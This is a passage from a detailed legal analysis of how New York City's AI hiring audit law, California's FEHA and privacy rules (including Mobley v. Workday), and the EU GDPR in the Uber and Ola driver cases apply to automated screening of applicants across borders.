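- The employer gives the output more weight than any other criterion.
- The employer uses the output to overrule a conclusion that people or other factors had produced.

The software that rejected Inês probably falls within the first of these, since a score below the cut-off seems to have been enough to reject her. If a recruiter in Ohio had read her file and given the score no more weight than her experience, the law might not have applied. One critic quoted in Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) said that many employers use this as a loophole by claiming that a person is involved.

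An employer may use a covered tool only if an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year and the employer has published a summary of the results. For software that selects people, the auditor calculates the share of each group that advances, then divides it by the share for the most successful group to get an "impact ratio". In an example from the city's rules, 667 of 1,390 men (48%) and 555 of 1,181 women (47%) advance, so the women's impact ratio is 0.979. For software that gives scores, the auditor instead uses the share of each group that scores above the sample's median. The auditor makes these comparisons by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by the two combined.

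The law sets no passing mark, so an employer whose audit shows a large gap may keep using the tool, although discrimination laws still apply. Only the employer must ensure that an audit takes place. The California vendor may arrange one for its customers but is not required to.

The employer must separately notify each candidate "who resides in the city" at least ten business days before using the tool. The notice must say that the employer will use the tool and which qualifications and characteristics it will assess. It must also allow the candidate to request an alternative selection process or an accommodation.

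### What "in the city" means

Both duties apply only "in the city", a phrase the council did not explain. The statute also defines an employment decision as screening people "for employment or employees for promotion within the city". "Within the city" could describe the screening, which would let an employer avoid the duties by screening from Ohio, or the employment, which would make the place of screening irrelevant.

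The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's June 2023 guidance, *Automated Employment Decision Tools*, applies the city's law on these tools based on where the job is, or where the employment agency is if one does the screening.

| Who uses the tool, and for what job | Does the law apply? |
|---|---|
| Employer, for a job at a New York City office at least part time | Yes |
| Employer, for a fully remote job associated with a New York City office | Yes |
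| Employer, for a fully remote job associated with an office elsewhere | No |
| Employment agency in New York City | Yes, apparently wherever the job is |
| Employment agency elsewhere | Only if the job meets one of the first two descriptions |

The law applies because the Ohio employer has assigned its remote job to its New York City office. The employer needs an audit no more than a year old before it screens anybody for the job, even if none of the applicants live in New York.

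The notice duty also applies only if the job is covered, but the applicant must live in New York City too. Of the 1,000 applicants, the 300 who live there must receive the notice. The 100 in California, the 550 elsewhere in the United States and the 50 in Portugal, including Inês, have no right to it.

Inês might still see a notice, because the department lets employers post a general one on the employment section of their websites ten business days before they start using the tool. After that period, they may score new applications immediately. If the Ohio employer instead emailed only the 300 city residents, it would have to wait ten business days before scoring their applications, but it could reject Inês within minutes without mentioning the software.

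Inês's score may also be used in the next audit. Auditors normally use data from the tool's past decisions, and the city does not limit those data to New Yorkers. An employer may limit them to one region, but the audit should explain why. Her score could help show that the software disadvantages women, but she would have trouble acting on that result. The department refers discrimination complaints to the city's Commission on Human Rights, which enforces the city's Human Rights Law, and a remote job might not count as a New York job under that law.

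### Moving the job on paper

The department does not define "associated with". *Null Compliance (2024)*, a study of how employers responded to the law, describes the remote jobs the law covers as those that primarily report to a New York City office. That test is clearer, but the wording is the researchers', not the city's. An office might also be associated with a job because it pays the salary, employs the manager or appears in the advertisement. In *Roddey*, the firm had given a worker in Georgia a New York telephone number and an email signature with the New York office's address, and had deducted New York taxes from her pay. Facts like these could help connect a remote job with an office, but they could also point to different offices.

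The ambiguity matters because an employer can easily assign a remote job to a different office. Suppose that the Ohio company assigned Inês's job to its Ohio headquarters before advertising it. The successful candidate would do the same work from the same place, but under the city's guidance the company would not need an audit or have to give notice. Even the 300 New York City residents would lose their right to be told about the software. The guidance would cover a person doing the job from Lisbon for the New York office, but not one of those residents doing it from a Brooklyn apartment for the Ohio office, even though all the resident's work would take place in the city.

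An employer could not fully rely on this. If the manager and the rest of the team stayed in New York, the city could argue that the job was still associated with the office there. The guidance is also only the department's general reading of the statute, and a court might read "within the city" differently. An employer, for example, might argue that a job done entirely from Ohio or Portugal is not employment within New York City, even if it belongs to an office there.

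Some other laws depend less on the location a company assigns to a single job. Since January 2026, the Illinois Human Rights Act has regulated the use of AI in hiring. According to *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (Cunningham and Witt, 2026), the Act generally covers employers with at least one employee in Illinois for 20 weeks of the year. Moving one vacancy to another location would not usually change whether an employer is covered.

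### Penalties and complaints

Local Law 144 mostly covers companies that the city can enforce it against, because the law is tied to offices and agencies in the city. The Ohio employer has premises in New York City, where officials can serve papers on it. The city can seek penalties before an administrative tribunal and can ask a court to order compliance.

The penalty is at most $500 each for the first violation and any others on the same day, and between $500 and $1,500 for each later one. Each day an employer uses an unaudited tool is a separate violation, so 30 days of use would cost at most $44,000. Each failure to notify a candidate is also a separate violation. If the Ohio employer failed to notify all 300 residents on its first day of violations, it could owe up to $150,000, and more if the failures continued on later days.

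Such penalties depend on somebody noticing the violation. In September 2024, more than a year after enforcement began, the department told Columbia News Service that it had received no complaints. RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026) reports two in the first two years. The complaint process may partly explain the low number, because the department asks complainants for the tool's name and type, which an applicant who never received a notice is unlikely to know.

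Few employers publish audits. A Cornell University study found them at only 18 of 391 companies, according to *New York City's Law for Disclosure of AI in Hiring Falls Short* (2024), an article from the state's society of accountants (NYSSCPA). Gerchick and colleagues (2025) searched for every audit published by early November 2024 and found some for about 2% of Fortune 500 companies. These figures do not measure violations, since some of the companies may not have been hiring in New York City or using a covered tool. Outsiders usually cannot tell whether a company that publishes no audit is ignoring a duty or has none.

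### The Comptroller's review

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of the city's enforcement of Local Law 144 between July 2023 and June 2025. The Comptroller judged the system "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The Comptroller's staff made test calls to 311, the city's telephone line for public services, and 75% of the calls about hiring tools never reached the department. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that an operator told one caller to complain to the employer.

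The department had also checked 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff examined the same 32 and found at least 17 potential violations, involving issues such as the auditors' independence, the data and how companies posted the results. Timko and Schmidt explain that the companies came from publications by Cornell and the American Civil Liberties Union that listed employers with published audits. The sample therefore included only companies that had at least tried to comply. It does not show how many others should have published an audit but did not, which is probably the larger problem.

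The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread violations and that limited resources had led it to rely mainly on complaints. It accepted 10 of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part, and promised clearer instructions for complainants, better tracking and closer checks of bias audits. But it declined to study why so few people complain, to set up a process for finding violations without a complaint, or to investigate fully the potential violations the Comptroller had identified. Employers that publish poor audits may now face more scrutiny, but the department is still unlikely to act against an employer that publishes nothing unless an applicant finds out and complains.

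The City Council does not appear to have amended Local Law 144 in 2026. Cunningham and Witt described the same audit and notice duties in August. The New York City Council's *Local Law 25 of 2026* (2026) orders a study of how automated tools affect city employees, including how the city hires them, but leaves the rules for private employers unchanged.

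## California's tests of who controls the software and who lives in the state

The Ohio employer might escape New York City's audit law by moving its remote job from the New York City office to its Ohio headquarters, but two California laws could still apply to the 1,000 applications because neither depends on where the job is. The Fair Employment and Housing Act (FEHA), the state's main law against discrimination at work, may apply because somebody in California took part in the decision. The state's privacy rules on automated decisions apply only to applicants who live in California.

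### The complaint against Workday

The leading case on FEHA and screening software is *Mobley v. Workday*. Workday, which has its headquarters in California, sells human resources software to employers. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, says he has applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's platform since 2017 and got none of them. He sent one application at 12:55 a.m. and was rejected at 1:50 a.m. In February 2023 he sued Workday, not the employers, in federal court in California for race, age and disability discrimination.

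Suing Workday made sense because it was the only company involved in every rejection, but the federal discrimination laws bind employers and employment agencies, and Workday said it was only a software supplier. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*, Judge Rita Lin dismissed the first complaint in January 2024 because it contained too few facts to show that Workday was an employment agency, an indirect employer or an employer's agent. She let Mobley amend it, and he filed a longer version the next month.

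### The vendor as the employer's agent

The amended complaint survived the motion to dismiss on the agent theory. Federal law defines an employer to include "any agent of" an employer. An agent here is a person or company that acts for another, with or without AI. In the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024), Lin held that a vendor can be liable as an agent if employers delegate to it a job they traditionally do themselves. Rejecting applicants is such a job, and Mobley plausibly alleged that Workday's customers had delegated it to Workday.

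Lin distinguished Workday from the maker of a spreadsheet. If an employer uses a spreadsheet to sort applicants by date of birth and discards everyone over 40, the spreadsheet company and the email provider that delivers the rejections take no part in choosing whom to hire. Workday's software allegedly used machine learning to recommend some applicants and reject others, which is more than applying the employer's criteria "in a rote way".

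She also tested Workday's position with a hypothetical in which a vendor knowingly sells employers a tool that screens out graduates of historically Black colleges, and the employers don't know it does this. Workday's lawyer accepted that nobody could accuse an employer of intentional discrimination unless it knew what was happening. Lin concluded that, without liability for agents, apparently nobody would be liable for intentional discrimination in that case.

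The court ruled against Mobley on several other points. It held that Workday was not an employment agency, because it did not find candidates for employers. Mobley had not alleged facts showing that Workday meant to discriminate, which left only claims of disparate impact, where a practice disadvantages a protected group whatever its purpose. His first claim under FEHA, that Workday helped its customers discriminate, failed because he had not identified any customer that had done so.

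### A nationwide group of older applicants

In May 2025 Lin allowed the age claim to go forward as a collective action, which other people can join by opting in. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025) covers people aged 40 and over who applied through Workday's platform from 24 September 2020 onward and "were denied employment recommendations". A person qualifies if Workday's AI scored, sorted, ranked or screened the application, the result was not a recommendation to hire, and Workday either passed that result to the employer or rejected the person automatically.

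Workday objected that the group had no members because the company "does not offer 'employment recommendations'". Lin pointed to a Workday tool that compares the skills in an application with those in the job posting and reports the match to the employer as "strong", "good", "fair" or "low". A person with a "low" score could count as not recommended by Workday, even if a human later made the choice. The parties still had to agree on where to draw the line between being recommended and not being recommended.

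The group could be very large. Workday told the court that employers had rejected 1.1 billion applications using its software during the period, although many of those would fall outside the group's definition. Lin answered that widespread discrimination, if it had occurred, was no reason to keep people from hearing about the case. In July 2025 she added applicants screened by HiredScore, a product Workday had acquired, and in December she approved a plan for notifying potential members.

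Because the age claim rests on a federal statute, applicants in different American states need not show a connection with California. Inês's position is less clear. The definition of the group does not mention residence, but the court described the collective as nationwide and did not have to decide whether an applicant in Portugal could join. Where the screening took place became important only when the plaintiffs returned to state law.

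### How California law came to cover applicants elsewhere

In November 2025 the plaintiffs asked to add three more named applicants and new claims under FEHA for discrimination based on sex, race and age. Lin dismissed the California claims on 6 March 2026. The employment lawyer Bussing explains in *What the Court Actually did in Mobley v. Workday* that some of the plaintiffs lived outside California and the complaint contained no facts connecting them with the state. She predicted that the plaintiffs would simply add such facts.

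They did so three weeks later. HR Dive reports that the new complaint alleged that at least one member of the affected class had lost jobs in California. It also alleged, more ambitiously, that Workday designed, developed, maintained and controlled its tools from its California headquarters. If that was enough, the location of the applicants and the jobs would not matter.

Lin accepted it on 22 June 2026. Maatman, Brown and Underwood give the fullest published account of her order in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion*. The complaint alleged that the "screening, scoring, and rejection" of the plaintiffs' applications started in California and that Workday carried them out from there. Lin held that this amounted to "material participation" in the employment decisions by an actor in California, so the plaintiffs had alleged a sufficient connection between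 the state and the conduct they complained about.

In an earlier case in the same court, Michael Paparella, who lived in Arizona, sued his former employer, Plume Design, under FEHA after it dismissed him. In 2022 the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that his complaint lacked the necessary connection to California because he had neither lived nor worked there. The Workday plaintiffs' complaint had the same weakness until they described what Workday did in the state.

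The state's own regulation also bases protection on conduct, though its wording is awkward. The California Civil Rights Department's *Final Unmodified Text of Proposed Employment Regulations Regarding Automated Decision Systems* (2025) provides that employees outside California lack FEHA's protection if the unlawful conduct "did not occur in California", or if decision-makers or participants there did not ratify it. Read literally, the "or" means that these employees are protected only if the conduct both occurred in California and was ratified there. Reading the regulation to require only one of the two fits better with a rule meant to reach wrongdoing inside the state, and is closer to Lin's approach.

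### What *Raines* added

Workday also argued that if FEHA did not apply to an employer, it could not apply to that employer's agent. Many of Workday's customers are employers outside California filling jobs outside California.

The California Supreme Court answered this question in *Raines v. U.S. Healthworks Medical Group*, a 2023 decision about medical examinations. Kristina Raines had a job offer that depended on passing a screening by U.S. Healthworks, a medical company acting for the employer. She refused to answer a question about her last menstrual period, and the employer withdrew the offer. She sued U.S. Healthworks, and a federal appeals court asked the California Supreme Court whether FEHA allows such a claim directly against an employer's agent.

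The California Supreme Court held that a business acting as an employer's agent can be directly liable under FEHA if it has at least five employees and does work for the employer that FEHA regulates (*Supreme Court Minutes*, 2023). The court based this on the statute's wording and history, federal decisions about similar language, and public policy.

Lin read *Raines* to mean that Workday is liable for its own conduct, regardless of whether its customers are liable. This reading separates where the vendor acted from where the employer and the job are. Without *Raines*, a court would have had to decide whether FEHA covered each customer, and most applicants outside California would probably have been excluded from the state claims.

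In *Raines*, the California Supreme Court declined to decide how much the employer's control over the unlawful act matters, which leaves Workday some room to defend itself. Customers can turn Workday's AI features on or off, and Workday says they can ignore the results. If the evidence shows that employers dictated the outcomes, Workday could argue that it was more like the spreadsheet company than the medical screener.

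### Workday's objections

Workday also argued that applying FEHA to applicants based outside California who sought jobs in other states and countries would be extraterritorial, according to Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026), a Reuters report. Lin replied that wrongful conduct inside California is not extraterritorial, wherever the injured worker lives.

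At the hearing a week earlier, she had called Workday's position "odd". Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* reports that she thought it would expose a California company to "the laws of all 50 states and countries around the world". If the vendor's location did not determine the law, each applicant's or employer's location might. One statute that a company can read in advance is easier to follow than 50. But even if California law applies, New York law still applies to New York jobs, so a vendor may have to comply with both.

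The better argument for Workday comes from *Sullivan v. Oracle*, which the California Supreme Court decided in 2011. Oracle, then based in California, had decided there that certain instructors were not entitled to overtime pay. Some of them lived outside California and had worked in other states. The court refused to apply California's unfair competition law to their overtime in those states because the unlawful act was failing to pay them, not adopting a mistaken policy in California.

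Workday could similarly argue that designing a biased hiring model in California is not unlawful in itself, and that the wrong occurs when an employer in Ohio or New York fails to hire somebody. The plaintiffs can reasonably reply that Workday is accused of doing the scoring and rejecting in California, as well as designing the software there. If the rejection is the discriminatory act, it is more like Oracle's failure to pay than its internal policy. A higher court could still disagree.

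Outside court, a Workday spokesperson told HR Dive that the company's tools "don't make hiring decisions in California or anywhere else", that customers keep full control, and that the software evaluates qualifications, not protected traits. But Lin's earlier rulings require only that the tool take part in the decision, not that it make the final one. The EU's Court of Justice went further in a credit case, holding that a score can itself be the decision.

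### Allegations and proof

The June order ruled on a motion to dismiss, so the judge assumed that the factual claims in the complaint were true and asked whether they would support a legal claim. Nobody has yet proved that Workday's software disadvantages any group, or that the company screens people from California in the way the complaint describes. In Duane Morris' *The Class Action Weekly Wire*, a partner at the firm stresses that the decision is not a final ruling on the merits. Lin also has not certified a class for the FEHA claims.

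In the same order, Lin dismissed a claim about Asian American applicants, which one plaintiff had added without permission, and a theory that Workday was liable because it used the same tools to hire its own staff. She kept a disability claim by a cancer survivor with asthma, who alleged that software can infer illness from signs such as gaps in employment and medical leave.

Proof of a disparity may be hard to obtain. On 29 May 2026 another judge, Laurel Beeler, refused to make Workday hand over the results of its bias tests. Maatman, Brown and Underwood, in *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing And Applicant Data*, explain that attorney-client privilege protected the data because Workday's lawyers had curated it and used the results. The plaintiffs will need to calculate any disparity from other records. New York City's audit law, though poorly enforced, does require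 employers to publish some figures.

The federal appeals court probably won't rule for some time. In July 2026, according to Law360, Lin refused to let Workday immediately appeal her decision that job applicants can bring disparate impact claims under the federal age law. Two other federal appeals courts have rejected such claims, so that issue may well reach a higher court eventually. Lin's refusal did not concern the FEHA ruling.

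### Inês and the California vendor

The allegations against Workday match Inês's case fairly well, because her vendor is run from California and built its model there. The plaintiffs' theory concerns where a company designs and controls its tools, so the servers' location in Virginia should matter no more than server location did in the patent cases.

The employer's part in her rejection is a bigger obstacle. Staff in Ohio entered the job requirements and chose the cut-off. If the software had only checked whether she held a particular licence, it would have resembled the spreadsheet. But a trained model produced the score to which the cut-off was applied. On the allegations that Lin accepted, producing that score is probably enough participation by the vendor.

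The same reasoning applies to the other 999 applicants, because the vendor did the same thing to each of them. As far as location is concerned, FEHA could therefore cover all of them. Each applicant would still need a claim of discrimination, with evidence that the model disadvantages a protected group to which she belongs.

Enforcement is relatively easy because the vendor has its headquarters in California, so the courts there have jurisdiction over it and can collect a judgment from its property. An applicant in Lisbon would face the cost of a foreign lawsuit, but not the risk of winning a judgment that nobody will enforce. The theory's weakness is that it targets the vendor and does not by itself make the Ohio employer liable under California law.

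A vendor could respond by moving to another state, since where its engineers work can be as arbitrary as where the dismissal decision was made in *Hoffman*. But moving a headquarters and the people who run a product is far more expensive than renting a server in another state, and the new state will have its own discrimination laws.

### The privacy rules for California residents

The first test under California's rules on automated decision-making technology is whether the applicant lives in the state. The rules were issued under the California Consumer Privacy Act (CCPA), which has covered job applicants' data in full since January 2023. The state's privacy agency completed them in September 2025 and they took effect on 1 January 2026, but businesses have until 1 January 2027 to comply with the main duties on automated decisions.

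The CCPA protects a "consumer", which it defines as a natural person who is a California resident under the state's tax rules. Those rules count anyone who is in California for more than a temporary or transitory purpose, and anyone whose permanent home is there but who is temporarily away. A Californian who applies for a job while on holiday in Lisbon is therefore still a resident, but a Portuguese tourist who applies from a hotel in San Francisco is not.

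The duties fall on a "business", meaning a for-profit company that does business in California, decides why and how to process residents' personal information, and meets one of three tests:

- It has annual revenue above a threshold, which rose to $26.625 million in 2025.
- It buys, sells or shares the personal information of at least 100,000 residents or households.
- It earns at least half of its revenue from selling or sharing personal information.

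The Ohio employer might be large enough for the CCPA to apply, but it must also be "doing business in California", a phrase the law does not define. An employer with staff or customers in the state clearly meets this test. If the Ohio employer's only link to California is that 100 residents answered an advertisement for a remote job, it could argue that it does not do business there. The vendor would usually count as the employer's service provider, so it would have to assist the employer but would not have to notify applicants itself.

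The automated-decision rules apply when a business uses technology to replace, or substantially replace, human decision-making in a "significant decision". These include decisions about hiring, promotion, pay, dismissal, loans, housing, education and healthcare. The rules do not apply if a person knows how to interpret the output, reviews it along with any other relevant information, and has authority to change the result. A recruiter who clicks "approve" on every rejection would not meet this standard.

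New York City's definition is wider in one respect, because it can cover a tool even when a recruiter considers its score, if the recruiter gives that score more weight than any other criterion. In California, real human review is enough to avoid the automated-decision duties. The software presumably treated the 100 Californians in the pool as it treated Inês, and whether those duties apply to their applications depends on whether the recruiter in Ohio ever looked at their files.

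If the rules apply, the employer must give applicants a notice before it uses the technology. The notice must explain the purpose, how the system works in general and what rights applicants have. Applicants can later ask the employer to explain the system's logic and how the output led to the decision. The employer must also let applicants opt out, unless it uses the system solely to assess their ability to do the job and the system works for that purpose without unlawful discrimination.

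The employer must also assess the risks of using such technology for significant decisions. If the use began before 2026 and continues, the employer must complete the assessment by the end of 2027 and submit information about it to the agency by 1 April 2028.

The statute exempts the collection, sale or sharing of information if "every aspect of that commercial conduct takes place wholly outside of California". The business must have collected the information while the resident was outside California, no part of any sale may have occurred in the state, and the business may not have sold information that it collected while the resident was there. A Californian who applies from her home in Oakland is in the state when the careers page collects her CV, so the exemption does not cover the Ohio employer. It might if she applied during a trip to Nevada, but a vendor's work in California could still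 place part of the conduct in the state.

Because of these conditions, the privacy rules protect at most 100 of the applicants. They do not protect Inês, although the company that scored her is in California.

| | FEHA, on the theory in *Mobley* | Privacy rules on automated decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Connecting factor | The vendor's conduct in California | The applicant's residence in California |
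| Main target | The vendor | The Ohio employer, if it is a covered business |
| Applicants within reach | Up to 1,000 | At most 100 |
| Inês | Possibly | No |
| Who can bring a case | Applicants and the state | The privacy agency and the attorney general |

Applicants cannot sue over a missing notice, because the CCPA allows private lawsuits only for certain data breaches. The agency can act, however, and in September 2025 it announced a $1.35 million fine against Tractor Supply, a Tennessee-based retailer, partly because the company had not told California job applicants about their privacy rights. Tractor Supply has shops in California, which made it easy to bring under the state's law.

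California's rules would be harder to enforce against an Ohio employer with nothing in California. A California court would first need jurisdiction over the employer. Ohio would also have a weaker duty to honour a penalty than a damages award, because the U.S. Supreme Court has long held that states need not enforce each other's penal judgments. The parties could then dispute in Ohio whether a privacy fine counts as penal.

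### What the federal Constitution allows

In *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), the U.S. Supreme Court considered whether a state exceeds its powers when its law changes how companies in other states behave. California had banned the sale of pork from pigs whose mothers were kept in very tight confinement, wherever the farm was. Almost all the pork Californians eat comes from other states, so farmers there would bear most of the cost of compliance.

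The producers relied on the "dormant" Commerce Clause, a doctrine that limits state interference with trade between states even when Congress has not acted. They asked for an almost automatic ban on state laws that in practice control business outside the state. All nine justices rejected that rule. Many ordinary state laws affect behaviour elsewhere, and the doctrine's main purpose is to stop states from favouring their own businesses. The justices divided over a second argument, that the burden on trade outweighed the benefit to California, but the producers lost on that too.

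The privacy rules resemble the pork law. They protect people in California, and the Ohio employer can limit its compliance to applicants there. If the employer uses one procedure for all 1,000 applicants because it is cheaper than two, the rules have an effect outside the state, but of a kind the Court was prepared to tolerate. The employer could still object to the burden, but it would have to show more than inconvenience.

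FEHA reverses the pattern, because California would regulate a company's conduct within the state for the benefit of people elsewhere. The decision on pork distinguished an earlier case about a law that directly regulated transactions by people with no connection to the state. Workday, a California company, could hardly claim to have no connection to California.

The more relevant limit may be due process, which restricts a state's power to apply its own law to a dispute. In *Phillips Petroleum v. Shutts* (1985), a Kansas court had applied Kansas law to the claims of some 28,000 people who were owed interest on gas royalties. About 97% of those people and over 99% of the gas leases had no apparent connection with Kansas. The Supreme Court held that Kansas could not apply its law to all of the claims merely because they were in one lawsuit. The state needed a significant connection with each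 class member's claims.

If the allegations against Workday are true, California has such a connection with every applicant, since the screening that harmed them came from there. The factual dispute about control therefore matters under the Constitution as well as under FEHA. If employers in Texas or Ohio set the criteria and the software only applied them, California's only connection with their applicants would be that the software's supplier is based there.

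### Federal pre-emption

Congress can override state law when acting within its powers, which is called pre-emption. But Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, the main federal law on employment discrimination, leaves state discrimination laws in place unless they require or permit something that Title VII forbids. A vendor can therefore face federal and California claims over the same software, as Workday does.

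Laws specifically about AI are more exposed to federal override and court challenges. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation from a budget bill. In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and directing his advisers to prepare legislation to override them. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, and by early December 2026 Congress had not passed a general override. If it did, the privacy rules on automated decisions would be an obvious target, and FEHA would be a less likely one because it prohibits discrimination by any method.

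### Leaving a state's residents out

A company that dislikes a law based on residence can refuse to deal with the residents, which is cheaper than challenging the law in court. Some employers did this in Colorado, where a law in force since January 2021 requires employers to state the pay in job advertisements. The law covers any employer with at least one employee in Colorado, and it extends to remote jobs because somebody could do them from there.

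In 2021 a number of national employers advertised remote jobs as open to people anywhere in the United States except Colorado. The Wall Street Journal reported on the practice that June, and a website called Colorado Excluded collected examples. These sources show that recognisable companies excluded Coloradans, but not how common the practice was. There is no total to compare the list of advertisements with, and an employer could also have discarded applications from Colorado without saying so.

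Colorado's labour department responded in July 2021 that any employer with an employee in the state had to include the pay in advertisements for remote jobs, even if it excluded Coloradans from applying. A recruiters' association had argued in federal court that the rules interfered with trade between states, but a judge had refused to suspend them in May 2021. Excluding Coloradans also became less attractive once larger states, including California and New York, adopted their own pay-disclosure laws.

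The privacy rules are easier to avoid by excluding Californians, because the rules protect applicants individually. If the Ohio employer announced that it would not consider Californians, and none applied, it would have no automated decisions about residents to explain. It would lose a tenth of its applicants, which is a large loss to accept to avoid giving a notice. Exclusion would not work if the employer let Californians apply and had the software reject them by address, since that would itself be an automated hiring decision about a resident.

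Excluding Californians would not affect the FEHA theory, because the vendor would still be working from California when it screened the remaining 900 people, including Inês. To avoid that law, the employer would have to choose a vendor that designs and runs its software outside California.

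## Why British and Portuguese Uber drivers sued in Amsterdam

California's discrimination law may cover applicants anywhere if a company in California took part in rejecting them. The GDPR similarly protects people anywhere if a company handles their data as part of the work of an office in the EU. This rule helped Uber and Ola taxi drivers who lived and drove in Britain and Portugal. They sued in the Netherlands and, on appeal, won most of what they asked for.

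### A Dutch company behind the app

Uber's parent company is in San Francisco, but its European headquarters, Uber B.V., is in Amsterdam. According to *Amsterdam District Court rules on automated decision making Uber*, an article from the Dutch law firm De Clercq, British drivers turned to Uber B.V. because it owns the app and Uber's British company does not. The drivers also sued the Dutch subsidiary of Ola, whose parent company is in Bangalore.

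Article 3(1) of the GDPR applies to controllers and to processors (companies that handle data on a controller's behalf). It does not mention where the person whose data is processed lives, and the regulation's preamble says that nationality and residence make no difference. A driver in London therefore has the same rights against the Dutch company as a driver in Rotterdam.

Article 79 allows a claim where the company is established or where the person lives, so the driver in Portugal could choose between Dutch and Portuguese courts. The British drivers' union, the App Drivers & Couriers Union (ADCU), filed the case about closed accounts in October 2020, according to UK Human Rights Blog's *Amsterdam Court orders reinstatement of Uber drivers dismissed by algorithm* (2021). Britain had left the EU by then, but EU law applied there until the end of that year. A British driver suing under the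 EU regulation today could rely only on the company's establishment, because Britain is no longer a member state.

Suing in Amsterdam also meant that one court could hear drivers from both countries and enforce its orders against a company in its own city. British drivers now have another reason to prefer EU law because the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 loosened Britain's own limits on automated decisions. But Uber could end their coverage under Article 3(1) by giving a British company sole charge of their data and ending Amsterdam's involvement with it.

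Inês cannot use Article 3(1) of the GDPR if neither the Ohio employer nor the California vendor has an office in the EU. She would need the GDPR's separate rule for companies without one.

### Two reviewers in Krakow

The main case concerned four drivers, one of them based in Portugal, whose accounts Uber had closed for alleged fraud. BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment*, a law firm's summary of the appeal, reports that Uber's messages to three of them did not explain what they were accused of doing. Software had looked for signs of fraud using dozens of rules. Uber said that two members of its risk team then investigated each case under internal protocols, and that it closed an account only if both agreed. If that was right, the decisions were not solely automated and Article 22 did not apply.

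The Amsterdam District Court accepted Uber's account in March 2021 because the drivers had not contested it, and Dutch civil courts treat an uncontested statement as proven (Gellert, van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2021, *The Ola & Uber judgments*). The ruling therefore gives little information about what the risk team had done.

On 4 April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal reached the opposite conclusion for three of the four drivers. It found that Uber had not explained how its staff influenced the outcome or what qualifications and knowledge they had. There was no evidence that anyone had contacted these three drivers or let them give their side. WageIndicator's *April 2023* summary of the case adds that Uber gave no examples or figures for drivers the team had spoken to after a temporary block and before deciding whether to make it permanent. The court concluded that the staff's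 review was not "much more than a purely symbolic act".

The remaining driver lost on this point because Uber said it had interviewed him before closing his account, and no one disputed this. The court thought the interview made real human involvement plausible enough. It is fairly weak evidence, because the interviewer may not have been free to disagree with the software. Under European guidelines, a reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision.

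The risk team worked in Krakow, Poland. Its location did not affect whether a Dutch court could hear the case or whether the GDPR applied, which under Article 3(1) does not depend on where the processing takes place. The location does not seem to have affected the finding on human review either. Worker Info Exchange, which brought the cases in support of the drivers, emphasises in *Historic digital rights win for WIE and the ADCU over Uber* (2023) that staff took the decisions remotely. But in the passage it quotes from the judgment, the court criticises the lack of information about the staff, not the distance, so review in Amsterdam would have been just as symbolic if the staff there had done equally little.

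The decisions also had to be serious enough for Article 22. The court readily found that they were, because Uber had ended the drivers' contracts, leaving the drivers unable to earn money through the app. The accusations of fraud could also endanger their taxi licences.

### What Uber and Ola had to disclose

Article 15 of the GDPR entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions, though its wording leaves some doubt about which ones. The Court of Appeal limited this right to solely automated decisions with legal or similarly significant effects, so the driver Uber had interviewed could not use it.

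Metikoš (2023), in *Leg het me nog één keer uit*, finds the court's reading understandable but argues that the text does not require it. In 2020, Austria's data-protection authority had ordered an explanation of a decision that was not fully automated. Metikoš prefers the Austrian approach because software can play a crucial part even when a person makes the final choice. Under the Dutch approach, a company that adds real human review avoids both the limits in Article 22 and the duty to explain the software.

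The court was more generous about what an explanation must contain. Uber had to tell the three drivers which factors it had considered and how much weight each had "at an aggregate level", and the information had to be complete enough for them to understand the reasons. Uber objected that this would reveal trade secrets and help people evade its fraud checks. The court replied that withholding everything was neither necessary nor proportionate to protect Uber's secrets.

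The EU's Court of Justice later took a similar position in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a case about a woman who was refused a mobile phone contract because of her credit score. It held that the credit-scoring company must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied to her data. If the company claims that some of the information is a trade secret, it must give that information to the regulator or court, which weighs the two sides' interests.

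The Court of Appeal decided two other cases on the same day. In one, six drivers wanted to know how Uber matched them with passengers, set fares and calculated ratings. The lower court had found that the drivers had not shown that the matching had a significant effect. A single fare would hardly have met the test either, but the Court of Appeal found that Uber's pricing system had a considerable effect "taken as a whole", because it applied to every ride and so determined what a driver could earn. According to WageIndicator's April 2023 summary of the case, Uber had to give access to the data within a month or face a penalty.

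In the other case, three British drivers sought information from Ola about its "fraud probability scores", its profiles of their earnings and its allocation of rides. In 2021, the District Court had ordered Ola to explain only a system that fined drivers for rides it classed as invalid. Gellert and colleagues believed even this was the first order of its kind in Europe. The appeal court also ordered Ola to explain the scores and profiles. It rejected Ola's argument that the requests abused data-protection rights because a union and a campaign group were behind them.

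### From daily penalties to an €825 million fine

Uber did not give all three drivers what the Court of Appeal had ordered. According to ADCU's *Uber ordered to pay €584,000 in penalties for failure to comply*, the company sent more information about the human review that the court had already dismissed as symbolic, but none about the profiling or the software's logic. It also tried to argue again that the decisions had not been automated.

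On 5 October 2023 the Amsterdam District Court ruled that Uber had failed to comply in the cases of two drivers, one from Britain and one from Portugal. Silicon Republic's *Uber fined for failing to explain AI firing of drivers* (2023) reports that Uber had sufficiently explained its decision about a third driver. The penalty of €4,000 a day had reached €584,000 and would keep growing until Uber complied. Uber owed this money to the drivers, not the state. The judge refused to suspend or cap the payments and said Uber might be deliberately withholding information to protect its business model.

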